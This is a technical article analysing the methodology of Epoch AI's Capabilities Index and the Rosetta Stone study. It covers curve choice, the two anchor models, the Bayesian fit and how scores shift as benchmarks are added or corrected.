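The Rosetta Stone study first replaced WinoGrande with other benchmarks as the anchor. It describes the resulting changes in capabilities and difficulties as very small and plots them as error bars, but doesn't give a number. Small changes are expected, because only the penalty can make a difference once the results are in common units. The test is good evidence that the penalty distorts the results very little.

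The Rosetta Stone study doesn't test how its anchor behaves when the data change. Suppose new scores implied that WinoGrande's slope was 10% steeper relative to the other benchmarks. Because the scale fixes that slope at 1, every gap on the scale would grow by 10%. GPT-5 would move from 2.65 to about 2.9, and progress would rise from 0.55 units a year to just over 0.6, even though no model had changed.

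In another test, the researchers refitted the model 100 times, each time dropping a random part of the benchmarks. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on a handful of benchmarks. Some of the spread may come from changes in the unit, since each refit can change WinoGrande's slope relative to the rest. Ho and colleagues say that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Most random subsets would lean the same way, because random selection tends to preserve the mix of subjects.

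Including the data from before 2023, about 100 scores, has a larger effect. The rate falls to 0.42 units a year, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.46. The capabilities themselves hardly move:

| Model | Main fit | With data from before 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 2.61 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 2.48 |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 2.08 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 1.62 |

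("High" refers to the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.)

The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 shrinks by about 6%, from 1.05 to 0.99, while the yearly rate falls by 24%. So most of the drop in the yearly rate must come from extending the trend line over a slower period, and only a little from changes in the scale. Extrapolated three years ahead, the main trend reaches about 4.4 units and the longer one about 3.8, a difference of more than a year's progress.

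GPT-3 scores 1.01 in the longer fit. On this scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0 units and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 0.6, although many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller. They also warn that the values for early models are based on little data.

### Why new benchmarks look too hard

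The study estimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks of 2025 to be well above the capability of every model then available. Ho and colleagues think these estimates are somewhat too high. Few models had done well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores lay on the flat lower end of the curve, where a large change in difficulty hardly alters the expected score.

An example shows why the errors tend to go upwards. Suppose a model at 2.0 scores 1% on a new benchmark and a model at 2.5 scores 3%. These two scores imply a slope of 2.2 and a difficulty of 4.05. Now change the second model's score by one percentage point, which is a single question on a test of 100:

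| Second model's score | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5.27 |
| 3% | 4.05 |
| 4% | 3.62 |

One lucky answer lowers the estimate by 0.4, while one unlucky answer raises it by 1.2, so the average estimate is too high even when the two are equally likely. More models or a penalty on large values would reduce this bias, but it only goes away once some model scores well above the floor.

The same flatness makes scores near the ceiling a less precise guide to a model's ECI. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the uncertainty by dividing the typical scatter of a benchmark's scores by the steepness of its curve at a given score. A score of 50% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of very hard problems, implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, whereas 95% implies 176, give or take 4. Since the logistic curve is symmetric, a score of 5% would also leave an uncertainty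 of 4 points, and 2% nearly 10. The calculation assumes equal scatter everywhere, but real scores scatter less near the ends, so the larger uncertainties are probably overestimates.

Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty has a limited effect on the models' positions, because a model that scores 3% on the new test is held in place by its results on other tests. The error matters more to someone who uses the difficulty to predict when models will reach 50% on the benchmark. At 0.55 units a year, the gap between 4.05 and 5.27 is more than two years. *The Price of Intelligence* fits the anchor benchmarks first because thinly scored benchmarks could also distort the rest of the scale.

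### Two curves that fit about equally well

The logistic curve is itself an assumption. Ho and colleagues began with the simpler idea that a model's score rises in a straight line with its capability until it reaches 0% or 100%, and adopted the logistic curve as a smooth version of that. They also tried the straight line itself, cut off at both ends:

expected score = slope × (capability − difficulty), limited to between 0 and 1

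The Rosetta Stone study compared a logistic curve with a clipped line by ten-fold cross-validation, fitting each to nine tenths of the scores, predicting the remaining tenth, and repeating this for every tenth. The logistic curve had an R² (the share of the variation in scores it explains) of 0.864 and a typical error of 9.9 percentage points, while the clipped line had an R² of 0.868 and a typical error of 9.7 points.

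The logistic curve does better by 18 points on each of two other measures, the information criteria AIC and BIC. Both curves have 253 parameters, so the difference is entirely due to closeness of fit. By the usual formula, the AIC values imply typical errors of 7.1 points for the logistic curve and 7.2 for the line, presumably on the same scores used for fitting. A difference of 18 would normally count as strong evidence, but that rule assumes independent errors, and the errors in scores from the same model are unlikely to be independent. The line is also slightly better at predicting scores left out of the fitting, so these results give little reason to prefer either curve.

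For the ranking of models this hardly matters, since a higher score means a higher capability on either curve. The gaps are another matter. Suppose a benchmark has a logistic slope of 1, and give the clipped line the same steepness in the middle, which is 25 percentage points per unit. The two curves then translate the same differences in score into these differences in capability:

| Scores of two models | Gap on the logistic curve | Gap on the clipped line |
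|---|---|---|
| 50% and 73% | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 73% and 88% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 88% and 95% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| 95% and 98% | 0.95 | 0.12 |

The curves nearly agree in the middle, but near the ceiling the logistic gap is about eight times as large. Fitting many benchmarks together reduces the disagreement, because a model near the ceiling of one test is often in the middle of a harder one. The best models may not have a harder test with useful scores, so the assumed curve affects the gaps between them most. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another, or about four months of progress, and gaps that small could easily change with the curve. The distance of about one unit between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is less likely to change, although Ho and colleagues compared only the curves' predictions and gave no rate of progress for the clipped line.

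Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that scores at the very end of the range still cause difficulty in the current index. Epoch AI changes a perfect score to 99.9% before fitting. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, 99.9% is 2.3 units above 99%, although a 100-question test could not distinguish two models at those levels.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Under the logistic formula, both rises multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. Whether they are equal in any other sense depends on the choice of curve. Replacing every capability on the Rosetta Stone scale with its exponential, and adjusting the benchmark curves to match, would leave every expected score unchanged but turn steady progress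 of 0.55 units a year into growth of 73% a year.

Agreement between benchmarks can't settle which curve to use. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. This is good support for ranking models in a single order, but the exponential version of the scale gives the same order. Ho and colleagues report that capabilities rose roughly in a straight line over time, even though the fit uses no release dates. Any of these curves would show a rise, but its straightness depends on choosing the logistic curve.

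## How Epoch pins its index to two models

Epoch AI sets the ECI's origin and unit by fixing the scores of two models. It assigns 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Epoch's page for the index still listed both values in early December 2026.

Epoch AI says the scale is arbitrary and that it chose these numbers to put the scores in "a convenient range". It may revisit them as it adds models and benchmarks. Epoch AI also compares the index to an IQ test, because both summarise performance on many kinds of task. The numbers 130 and 150 look like IQ scores, but while an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the population average, an ECI of 130 means only that a model is level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

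### The conversion

The fit first gives every model a capability C on a raw scale. Epoch AI then converts it:

score = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

The fraction is 0 for Sonnet and 1 for GPT-5. A model halfway between them scores 140, and a model as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Sonnet scores 170.

The capability estimates from Ho and colleagues can illustrate the formula, although the ECI itself uses newer data and a different fit. In their study, Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, a distance of 0.84, so one unit on their scale equals about 23.8 ECI points. OpenAI's o3, at 2.51, is five sixths of the way from Sonnet to GPT-5 and gets 146.7. GPT-4, at 1.60, is a quarter of that distance below Sonnet and gets 125.0. The last column of the table gives the scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026.

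| Model | Rosetta Stone capability | Converted | ECI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 150 | 150 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 133.8 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 | 130 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.5 |

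The converted values are all within about 1.5 points of the published ones. This agreement is reassuring but expected, because the two fits use the same formula and many of the same scores, and the anchors make them match at two points.

The formula removes both free choices in a latent scale, its zero point and its unit. Adding the same constant to every raw capability leaves both differences unchanged, and doubling every capability doubles both differences, so the fraction stays the same in either case. A change in the slope of the WinoGrande anchor stretches the Rosetta Stone scale, but that stretch would cancel in the ECI. An error in the position of either anchor model can still move the ECI scores.

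The choice of models affects the size of a point. Anthropic released a second model called Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, which Ho and colleagues put at 1.97. With that version at 130, the distance to GPT-5 would be 0.68 instead of 0.84, and every gap on the scale would contain about 24% more points. GPT-4 would fall from 125 to 119. Progress of 0.55 units a year would be 16 points a year instead of 13. None of this would reflect any change in the models, but someone who rebuilt the index with the wrong Sonnet and compared the result with Epoch AI's figures would see faster progress. Epoch AI's description of the scale gives only the name "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". The data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* identify it as the June version. (GPT-5 has several reasoning settings, which causes a similar ambiguity.)

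### The Bayesian fit

Epoch AI used to estimate the uncertainty of its scores by bootstrap, refitting the model many times on randomly resampled data to see how far the results move. Its September 2026 analysis used 500 refits. In November it switched to a Bayesian model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, with Emilia Álvarez, 2026) gives two reasons for the switch: better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare models directly.

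A Bayesian fit begins with a prior for each unknown, a distribution of its plausible values before seeing the data. It combines these priors with a likelihood, a formula for how probable the observed scores would be under any given set of values. The result is a posterior distribution, which describes the values that remain plausible. Epoch AI draws thousands of samples from it, each a complete set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that could have produced the scores.

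The priors on capability and difficulty are flat from −50 to 50. That range is very wide, since on a benchmark with the typical raw slope of 1, a capability gain of only 4.4 units raises a model's expected score from 10% to 90%. The prior on slopes is tighter and centred on 1, and the fit estimates their spread from the data. The starting guess for that spread puts about two thirds of slopes between 0.6 and 1.6. A benchmark with few scores therefore gets a slope near the typical one unless its scores clearly support a different value.

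The expected score comes from the same logistic formula as before. Real scores scatter around it, and Epoch AI describes the scatter with a beta distribution, which produces only values between 0 and 1. Each benchmark has its own noise level, σ, which the fit estimates:

standard deviation = 2σ × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

With σ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. The same formula gives the chance variation in scores on a test of independent questions, where σ = 0.1 corresponds to 25 questions and σ = 0.05 to 100.

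The noise level changes how much each benchmark counts. The least-squares fit of Ho and colleagues weighted every score equally. In the Bayesian fit, a score gives a more precise estimate of a model's capability if the benchmark has a steep slope and low noise. For a score near 50%, the resulting error in capability is about 4σ divided by the slope. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML both had a noise level of 0.1 (a made-up value), one ARC-AGI score would locate a model to within about 2 ECI points and one WeirdML score to within about 5, giving ARC-AGI nearly seven times the weight.

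Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 10% and 90%. If a model qualifies, Epoch uses all its scores, including those outside that range. The formula needs scores between 0 and 1, so the index leaves out benchmarks with Elo ratings. Artificial Analysis converts these ratings and includes them in its own index.

Epoch AI moves scores of exactly 0% or 100% slightly inwards because a beta distribution cannot produce them. Tim H criticises this adjustment. The table uses the published formula to show how much the size of the adjustment matters. It compares how well a perfect score on a benchmark with σ = 0.1 fits expected scores of 99% and 95%.

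| A perfect score enters as | Relative fit of 99% over 95% |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 1 |
| 99.9% | about 9 |
| 99.99% | about 84 |

The model's answers are the same in all three rows. Under the first setting, the perfect score is no evidence for placing the model at 99% rather than 95%, while under the last it is very strong evidence. Epoch AI uses the middle setting. The setting matters most for a strong model with several perfect scores on old benchmarks, and less if the model also has mid-range scores on harder tests. If the model is GPT-5, however, the setting moves the whole scale, because GPT-5 is one of the two models to which the index is pinned.

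### Temporary constraints

During the fit, Epoch AI fixes the raw scale by requiring the difficulties to sum to zero and the slopes to multiply to one.

On their own, these rules would make a poor permanent scale because both depend on the set of benchmarks. In the earlier example, under the rule for difficulties, adding a hard benchmark lowered every model's capability by a point. The rule for slopes similarly changes the size of the unit. Suppose three benchmarks have slopes of 0.5, 1 and 2, whose product is one, and a new benchmark with a slope of 4 is added. To bring the product back to one, the fit must multiply all four slopes by 0.71, which increases all gaps in capability by a factor of 1.41.

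The conversion to the anchored scale undoes both effects, because Sonnet and GPT-5 lose the same point as every other model and the distance between them grows by the same factor of 1.41. So the constraints only keep the calculation stable, and the two anchor models determine the published numbers.

### Why the anchors have no uncertainty

Epoch AI converts every posterior draw separately. Here are four invented draws for the two anchors and a newer model, X:

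| Draw | Sonnet, raw | GPT-5, raw | X, raw | Sonnet, ECI | GPT-5, ECI | X, ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 130 | 150 | 170.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 130 | 150 | 170.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 130 | 150 | 166.4 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 130 | 150 | 174.0 |

All three models have higher raw capabilities in the second draw than in the first, but the conversion removes the difference. In the third draw, only GPT-5's raw capability is higher than in the first. GPT-5 still scores 150, but X's score drops by almost four points even though its raw capability is the same. In the fourth draw, X's raw capability is higher.

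A full fit normally has 4,000 draws, from four runs of 1,000 each. Epoch AI publishes the mean of a model's converted values as the model's ECI, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as its 90% interval. Each anchor has the same converted value in every draw, so its interval has no width. GPT-5's capability is still uncertain, but the conversion moves that uncertainty into the intervals of the other models.

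Every interval therefore describes a position relative to the anchors. In the bootstrap scores of September 2026, which used the same two anchors, o3 scored 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Because GPT-5 is fixed at 150, the same interval places o3 between 1.5 and 4.7 points below GPT-5.

A model can therefore have a narrow interval simply because it resembles an anchor. If a resampled set of benchmarks favours OpenAI's models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both rise and the gap between them hardly changes. In September, GPT-5.1's interval was 2.3 points wide, while that of Claude Opus 4.5, which had almost the same score, was 4.7 points wide. The number and quality of the two models' test results may account for part of that difference.

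Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a poor way to tell whether the models differ, because their scores share the anchors' errors. Suppose two models score 170 and 174, and the only uncertainty is that the raw distance from Sonnet to GPT-5 might be 5% larger or smaller because GPT-5's position is uncertain. The first model's score then ranges from 168.1 to 172.1 and the second's from 171.9 to 176.3. The ranges overlap, but the second model leads by about four points throughout. With posterior draws, Epoch AI can compare the models directly by calculating the lead within each draw and counting how often it is positive.

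### Errors grow beyond the anchors

An error in either anchor has a limited effect on scores between the two, but its effect on scores outside them grows with distance. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is 44 points above Sonnet, while the two anchors are 20 points apart.

If a refit widens the gap between the anchors by 5% by raising the estimate for GPT-5, and leaves the other estimates unchanged, the model at 174 drops about two points, to 130 + 44/1.05, or 171.9. If the gap widens by 5% because the estimate for Sonnet falls instead, the same model drops only about one point. The table gives the new scores in both cases.

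| Old score | GPT-5's estimate rises | Sonnet's estimate falls |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| 126 | 126.2 | 127.1 |
| 140 | 139.5 | 140.5 |
| 162 | 160.5 | 161.4 |
| 174 | 171.9 | 172.9 |

If r is the fraction in the conversion formula (2.2 for a model at 174), a small error in GPT-5's position shifts the model's score by r times as much in the opposite direction, and an error in Sonnet's position shifts it by r − 1 times as much in the same direction. At 140, halfway between the anchors, r is 0.5 and the score moves by half of each error. If both anchors had independent errors of one point, the combined error would be 0.7 points at 140 and 2.5 points at 174. Epoch AI estimated that the frontier was rising by 14 points a year, so a year later it would be near 188, where the combined error would be about 3.5 points.

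The September intervals follow this pattern, more or less:

| Model | ECI | Width of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | 4.5 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 3.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 6.4 |

The anchors can't fully explain the width of the intervals. Weak old models have few informative scores, and so do new models that score near the maximum on most tests. Qwen3-Max sits between the anchors at 143.8, but its interval was still 17 points wide. OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, scored 50 with an interval from 10 to 119 in an Epoch AI study that relaxed the usual data requirements.

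An error in an anchor changes the other models' scores only linearly, so it doesn't affect their order or their relative rates of progress. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If the gap between the anchors widened by 5%, these rates would become 13.3 and 5.7, and the newer one would still be about 2.3 times the older. But a forecast that AI will reach some important ability at an ECI of 190 would need to change whenever the anchors shifted.

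The same reasoning applies to record scores. Bogaart and colleagues note that a score of 174 was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The trend line that Epoch AI fitted to the September scores passes through about 168 in early November. A 5% wider anchor gap would lower both figures and reduce the difference from 6 points to 5.7. But this assumes that the trend and the new score come from the same fit. The trend predates the Bayesian model and the score came after it, so part of the six-point difference could reflect the change of method.

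### Are these good anchors?

A good anchor needs a well-determined position, which requires many informative benchmark scores. If each score locates a model to within 5 points, sixteen independent scores locate it to within 1.25. Sonnet and GPT-5 were both leading models when they came out, and leading models are tested the most. They are also far enough apart on the index. If Epoch AI had chosen GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the gap between them would have been close to zero, and small errors in it would have caused large changes in other models' scores.

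The other attraction of using these two models is that they are familiar, although Ho and colleagues doubt how much this helps. They ask what anyone should expect a future system to do if it is two GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps above today's best. The same question applies to a model that scores 174, which is 1.2 Sonnet-to-GPT-5 jumps above GPT-5.

One answer Ho and colleagues explore is to convert capability into a time horizon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. Across the models they could match, Ho and colleagues found that capability predicted the logarithm of this horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. On the illustrative conversion above, their formula implies that the horizon doubles every 4.5 ECI points, close to the 5 points Epoch AI mentions.

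The two anchors do not fit this relation well. METR's time horizons, which Epoch AI reproduces alongside the December 2025 scores, are about 19 minutes for Sonnet and 137 minutes for GPT-5. That is just under three doublings over 20 points, or about 7 points per doubling. Between GPT-4, which has a 5-minute horizon, and GPT-5, the figure is close to 5 points. Sonnet seems to be the exception, since the November 2024 version of GPT-4o had practically the same ECI (129.8) but a horizon of only 9 minutes. The margins of error are wide (9 to 34 minutes for Sonnet, 4 to 18 for GPT-4o), so this pair alone is weak evidence.

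But it fits what Epoch AI knows about Claude models in general. METR's tasks are mostly software work. In *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* (2026), Alexander Barry, who now leads Epoch AI's work on the ECI, described an analysis that found Claude models systematically better at software engineering than their overall level would suggest, and worse at mathematics. An anchor with this profile makes the scale sensitive to the mix of subjects. Suppose Epoch AI added many coding benchmarks, and these raised Sonnet's estimated position by one point but left the other models' positions unchanged. Sonnet would still score 130, but GPT-4o would fall from 129.8 to 128.7, a model at 174 would rise to 175.3, and progress of 14 points a year would become 14.7. In practice the other models would move too, some in the same direction, so the net effect could be smaller.

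The problem of skill profiles also affects models other than Claude. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaced the single capability with four, labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale. However, it needed extra assumptions to settle on an answer, because the data filled only 6% of the possible combinations. Even with those assumptions, four of its ten runs placed some older models differently. The evidence for more than one dimension is therefore good, but the exact set of four is less certain.

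The same researchers also built a one-dimensional index that fixes Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its scores for the leading models differ from Epoch AI's, partly because it uses different benchmarks and treats each reasoning setting as a separate model. Pinning both indices to the same two models makes them agree at 130 and 150, but not at 174.

New benchmarks can also be too hard to help place the older anchor, Sonnet. The logistic curve implied by the earlier figures for FrontierMath's Tier 4 predicts a score of about 8.5% for GPT-5 and 0.2% for Sonnet. A model at 125 would get less than 0.1%, so running Sonnet on the test would give almost no information about its position. Outsiders also cannot test an old model once its developer withdraws it. The distance between the anchors therefore depends on older, easier benchmarks, and Epoch AI has to keep enough of them in the index for Sonnet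 to retain four scores between 10% and 90%.

The September intervals suggest that Sonnet's position may be less certain than GPT-5's. Several models just below Sonnet have lopsided ranges. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, at 129.1, could be 4.9 points lower but only 1.7 higher, and Llama 3.1-405B, at 129.0, could be 4.3 lower but only 1.8 higher. Error in Sonnet's own position would produce this pattern, because any resample that raised Sonnet would push all its neighbours down together. GPT-5's neighbours mostly have narrower and more even intervals. If Sonnet is the weaker anchor, its error matters less at the frontier than an equal error in GPT-5's position would, because at a score of 174 an error in Sonnet's position is multiplied by 1.2 and one in GPT-5's by 2.2.

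Heavy testing can also bias a model's score upward, because Epoch AI uses the best result on each benchmark and more results mean more chances of a lucky one. With three results that scatter by 2 percentage points, the best is on average 1.7 points above the typical result. If GPT-5 has more results per benchmark than newer models, its position is slightly too high and theirs are slightly too low.

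Epoch AI could shorten the distance from the anchors to the frontier without renumbering the scale. It could stop fixing GPT-5's score and instead fix Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, its estimated score in September. An error in the upper anchor would then shift the score of a model at 174 by about 1.4 times the error, instead of 2.2 times. But the swap would make permanent an estimate whose 90% interval ran from 159.3 to 165.8.

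## How Epoch's scores move when benchmarks are added

The two anchors keep their scores of 130 and 150 when the data change. Every other score depends on the results Epoch AI has collected by the time of the fit, and that collection has grown quickly. In autumn 2025, Epoch AI counted 1,123 scores for 147 models on 39 benchmarks. Another count from late 2025 is slightly lower, at 1,103 scores, 126 models and 37 benchmarks. An overview from June 2026 puts the number of benchmarks at 41, and by September Epoch AI had 59 and was publishing scores for 264 models.

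Epoch AI tells readers to expect scores to shift slightly as new data comes in, even for models with no new results, and says it may revisit the anchors. In July 2026, it added that these shifts rarely change the rankings much. Its dated tables are mostly consistent with this, but scores changed much more in late 2025, when the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 shrank by almost half.

### What came in and what went out

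The September 2026 list has 13 benchmarks that Epoch AI runs itself, 32 with scores from outside leaderboards, and 14 with scores from developers' reports. The last group is mostly old tests that current models saturate, such as WinoGrande, HellaSwag and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Epoch AI included them because a wider range of difficulty makes the estimates more precise. They also keep the lower anchor stable.

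Many of the additions came in the summer of 2026. Bogaart and colleagues reported in July that Epoch AI had added nine benchmarks to its database in June and another 13 since, seven of which feed into the index. The June batch covered agentic work, cybersecurity, algorithm engineering, forecasting and research-level physics. Two other recent additions are Epoch AI's own projects. MirrorCode, built with METR, tests whether models can recreate real programs from scratch, and EBR-bench tests whether they learn from experience when they play a complicated board game repeatedly.

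The index therefore now has more long tasks and more coding than a set of exam questions would, which could favour Claude models.

The September list also includes METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues compared time horizons with their own scale, but if someone repeated that comparison with the current ECI, some of the agreement would be built in, because the time horizons are now part of the index. The effect would probably be small, since they are one benchmark among 59.

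Epoch removes benchmarks less often than it adds them. The clearest case is the first version of FrontierMath, which Epoch leaves out for each model that has a score on the second version. Both versions are still on the list, in two parts each, so FrontierMath accounts for four of the 59 benchmarks. The computer-use test OSWorld is also listed with its successor, OSWorld 2.0.

### A refit in miniature

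A new benchmark's difficulty is unknown until models have taken it. The fit estimates the difficulty from the scores of models already on the scale, and the same scores can change those models' estimated capabilities. It estimates all the raw quantities together, and Epoch AI then converts them so that Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 again.

In a made-up example, an index has four models and one test, A, with a difficulty of 0. For simplicity, every slope is 1 and the fit minimises squared errors in log-odds, so each model's raw capability is the log-odds of its score. The publisher then adds test N, which only the two anchor models take.

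| Model | Test A | Test N | Raw capability before | Raw capability after | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 27% | 9% | −1.00 | −1.15 | 130 | 130 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 57% | 1.00 | 1.15 | 150 | 150 |
| X | 62% | not tested | 0.50 | 0.50 | 145 | 144.3 |
| Y | 92% | not tested | 2.50 | 2.50 | 165 | 161.7 |

1. The two new scores have log-odds of −2.3 and 0.3, which average −1. The average capability of the two models is 0, so test N has a difficulty of 1.
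2. With that difficulty, the old capabilities predict scores of 12% and 50% on test N. Sonnet did worse than predicted and GPT-5 did better. The two models are 2.0 units apart on test A and 2.6 units apart on test N, so the fit settles on 2.3 and moves each model by 0.15.
3. The conversion now spreads 20 index points over 2.3 raw units instead of 2.0. One raw unit is worth 8.7 points, down from 10.

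Y loses more than three points, although it has no new scores and its raw capability has not changed. (If the fit could also choose the slope of test N, a slope of 1.3 would reproduce both scores exactly and nothing would move. With a dozen models on a real benchmark, no slope is likely to fit them all.)

A model's score can also change while the anchors stay fixed. Suppose Sonnet and GPT-5 are still at −1 and 1, and model P's result on test A puts it at 1.5, or 155 on the index. P scores 50% on test B, so B's difficulty is also 1.5. Model Q has taken only test B and scores 73%, which puts it one unit higher, at 2.5, or 165.

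Then P takes a new test and gets the score expected of a model at 2.5. If many other models' scores have already settled the difficulty of test A and the new test, the fit moves P halfway, to 2.0. Because P scored 50% on test B, B's estimated difficulty also becomes 2.0. This raises Q to 3.0, or 170, a gain of five points, even though Q never took the new test.

The score of a model with results on twenty benchmarks would move much less than Q's, because one benchmark's revised difficulty would be only a small part of the evidence about that model. The models most susceptible to such shifts are those with few benchmark results and those far above the anchors.

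### Changes to the rules

Epoch AI has also changed how it prepares the scores and fits the model. The pages describing the rules don't always give the day a rule took effect, so some of these dates are ranges.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Between autumn and December 2025 | One score per model replaces one score per reasoning setting |
| Between June and September 2026 | FrontierMath v2 replaces v1 for models tested on both, and Epoch AI corrects the remaining v1 scores for errors in the problems |
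| November 2026 | A Bayesian fit replaces least squares |
| Between September and 1 December 2026 | A model needs four scores between 10% and 90%, instead of any four scores |

The autumn 2025 table listed each reasoning setting as a separate model with its own results. OpenAI's o1 had a result on OTIS Mock AIME, a mathematics test, only at medium effort, and a FrontierMath result only at high effort. This split could produce odd scores. GPT-5 did better at high effort than at medium effort on both OTIS Mock AIME (91% against 87%) and FrontierMath (27% against 25%), yet its index score was lower at high effort, at 149.63 against exactly 150. Its high-effort results on other benchmarks must have lowered the score, and the two settings may not have been tested on the same benchmarks.

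Epoch AI now combines a model's settings and takes its highest score on each benchmark. It only does this for versions with the same name and release date, so the different releases of GPT-4o stay separate. This puts more results behind each estimate, but the estimate may describe a combination of settings that nobody can run at once. It can also mislead someone who looks up a particular setting, because the score belongs to the model as a whole. In July 2026, for example, Epoch AI listed GPT-5.5 at 158.63 for both its low and extra-high settings. In autumn 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had separate scores of 142.5 with extended reasoning and 138.1 without.

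The upper anchor, the model set at 150, changed at the same time. In the autumn, it was GPT-5 at medium effort. In the table Epoch AI published in December, it was a single GPT-5 entry labelled "high", and since then it has been GPT-5 at its best. The relabelling has little effect by itself, since setting the high-effort version at 150 in the autumn table would have raised o3 only from 144.3 to 144.5.

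Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026, after an audit found errors in many of its problems. According to Digital Applied (2026), Epoch corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. In total, 147 of the 350 problems were corrected or removed, which matches the 42% in the title of Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch AI's posts.

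Many older models only have scores on the first version. Epoch AI treats 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% of those in Tier 4 as faulty, and rescales the scores so that the highest achievable one counts as 100%. For Tiers 1 to 3, this means dividing by 0.57. The autumn 2025 scores show the effect:

| Model | Original score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 27% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 18% |
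| Kimi K2 | 2% | 3.5% |

The correction also widens the gaps between models unevenly. In log-odds, the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grows by 20%, while the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 grows by only 4%. Changing FrontierMath's slope and difficulty cannot fully account for both increases, so the models' estimated capabilities change too.

Dividing by 0.57 assumes that no model gets credit on a faulty problem. If a model sometimes matches a faulty answer key, its rescaled score is too high. Epoch AI can make this correction only for benchmarks with a known error rate. It considers FrontierMath's original rate comparable to that of other major benchmarks, which suggests that some of the others also have an unmeasured ceiling below 100%. On those tests, the best models look further from perfect than they are.

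When a model has results on both versions of FrontierMath, the fit uses only the newer one. Otherwise nearly the same problems would count twice, as two halves of MMLU would in the study by Ho and colleagues. But this means no model links the two versions directly, so their relative difficulty has to be estimated through the other benchmarks.

Epoch AI added the rule on informative scores last. In September, any four benchmark results were enough for a model to get an ECI score. By 1 December, a model needed four results between 10% and 90%. The stricter rule may explain why an Epoch AI page from late 2026 ranks 242 models, down from 264.

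The rule also makes the index dependent on a supply of new, hard tests. The same page lists best scores of 100% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99% on ARC-AGI-1, 96% on ARC-AGI-2, 95% on SimpleBench and 94% on WeirdML. A leading model with scores like these would still need middle-range scores on four other benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, where the best score is 55%.

### How far published scores have moved

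Three of Epoch AI's tables show how the same models' scores changed over about nine months. For autumn 2025, this table uses each model's best-scoring setting.

| Model | Autumn 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.1 | 129.8 | 129.3 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.4 | 140.4 |
| o1 | 140.8 | 142.3 | 142.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.4 | 146.9 |
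| o3 | 144.3 | 146.8 | 147.1 |
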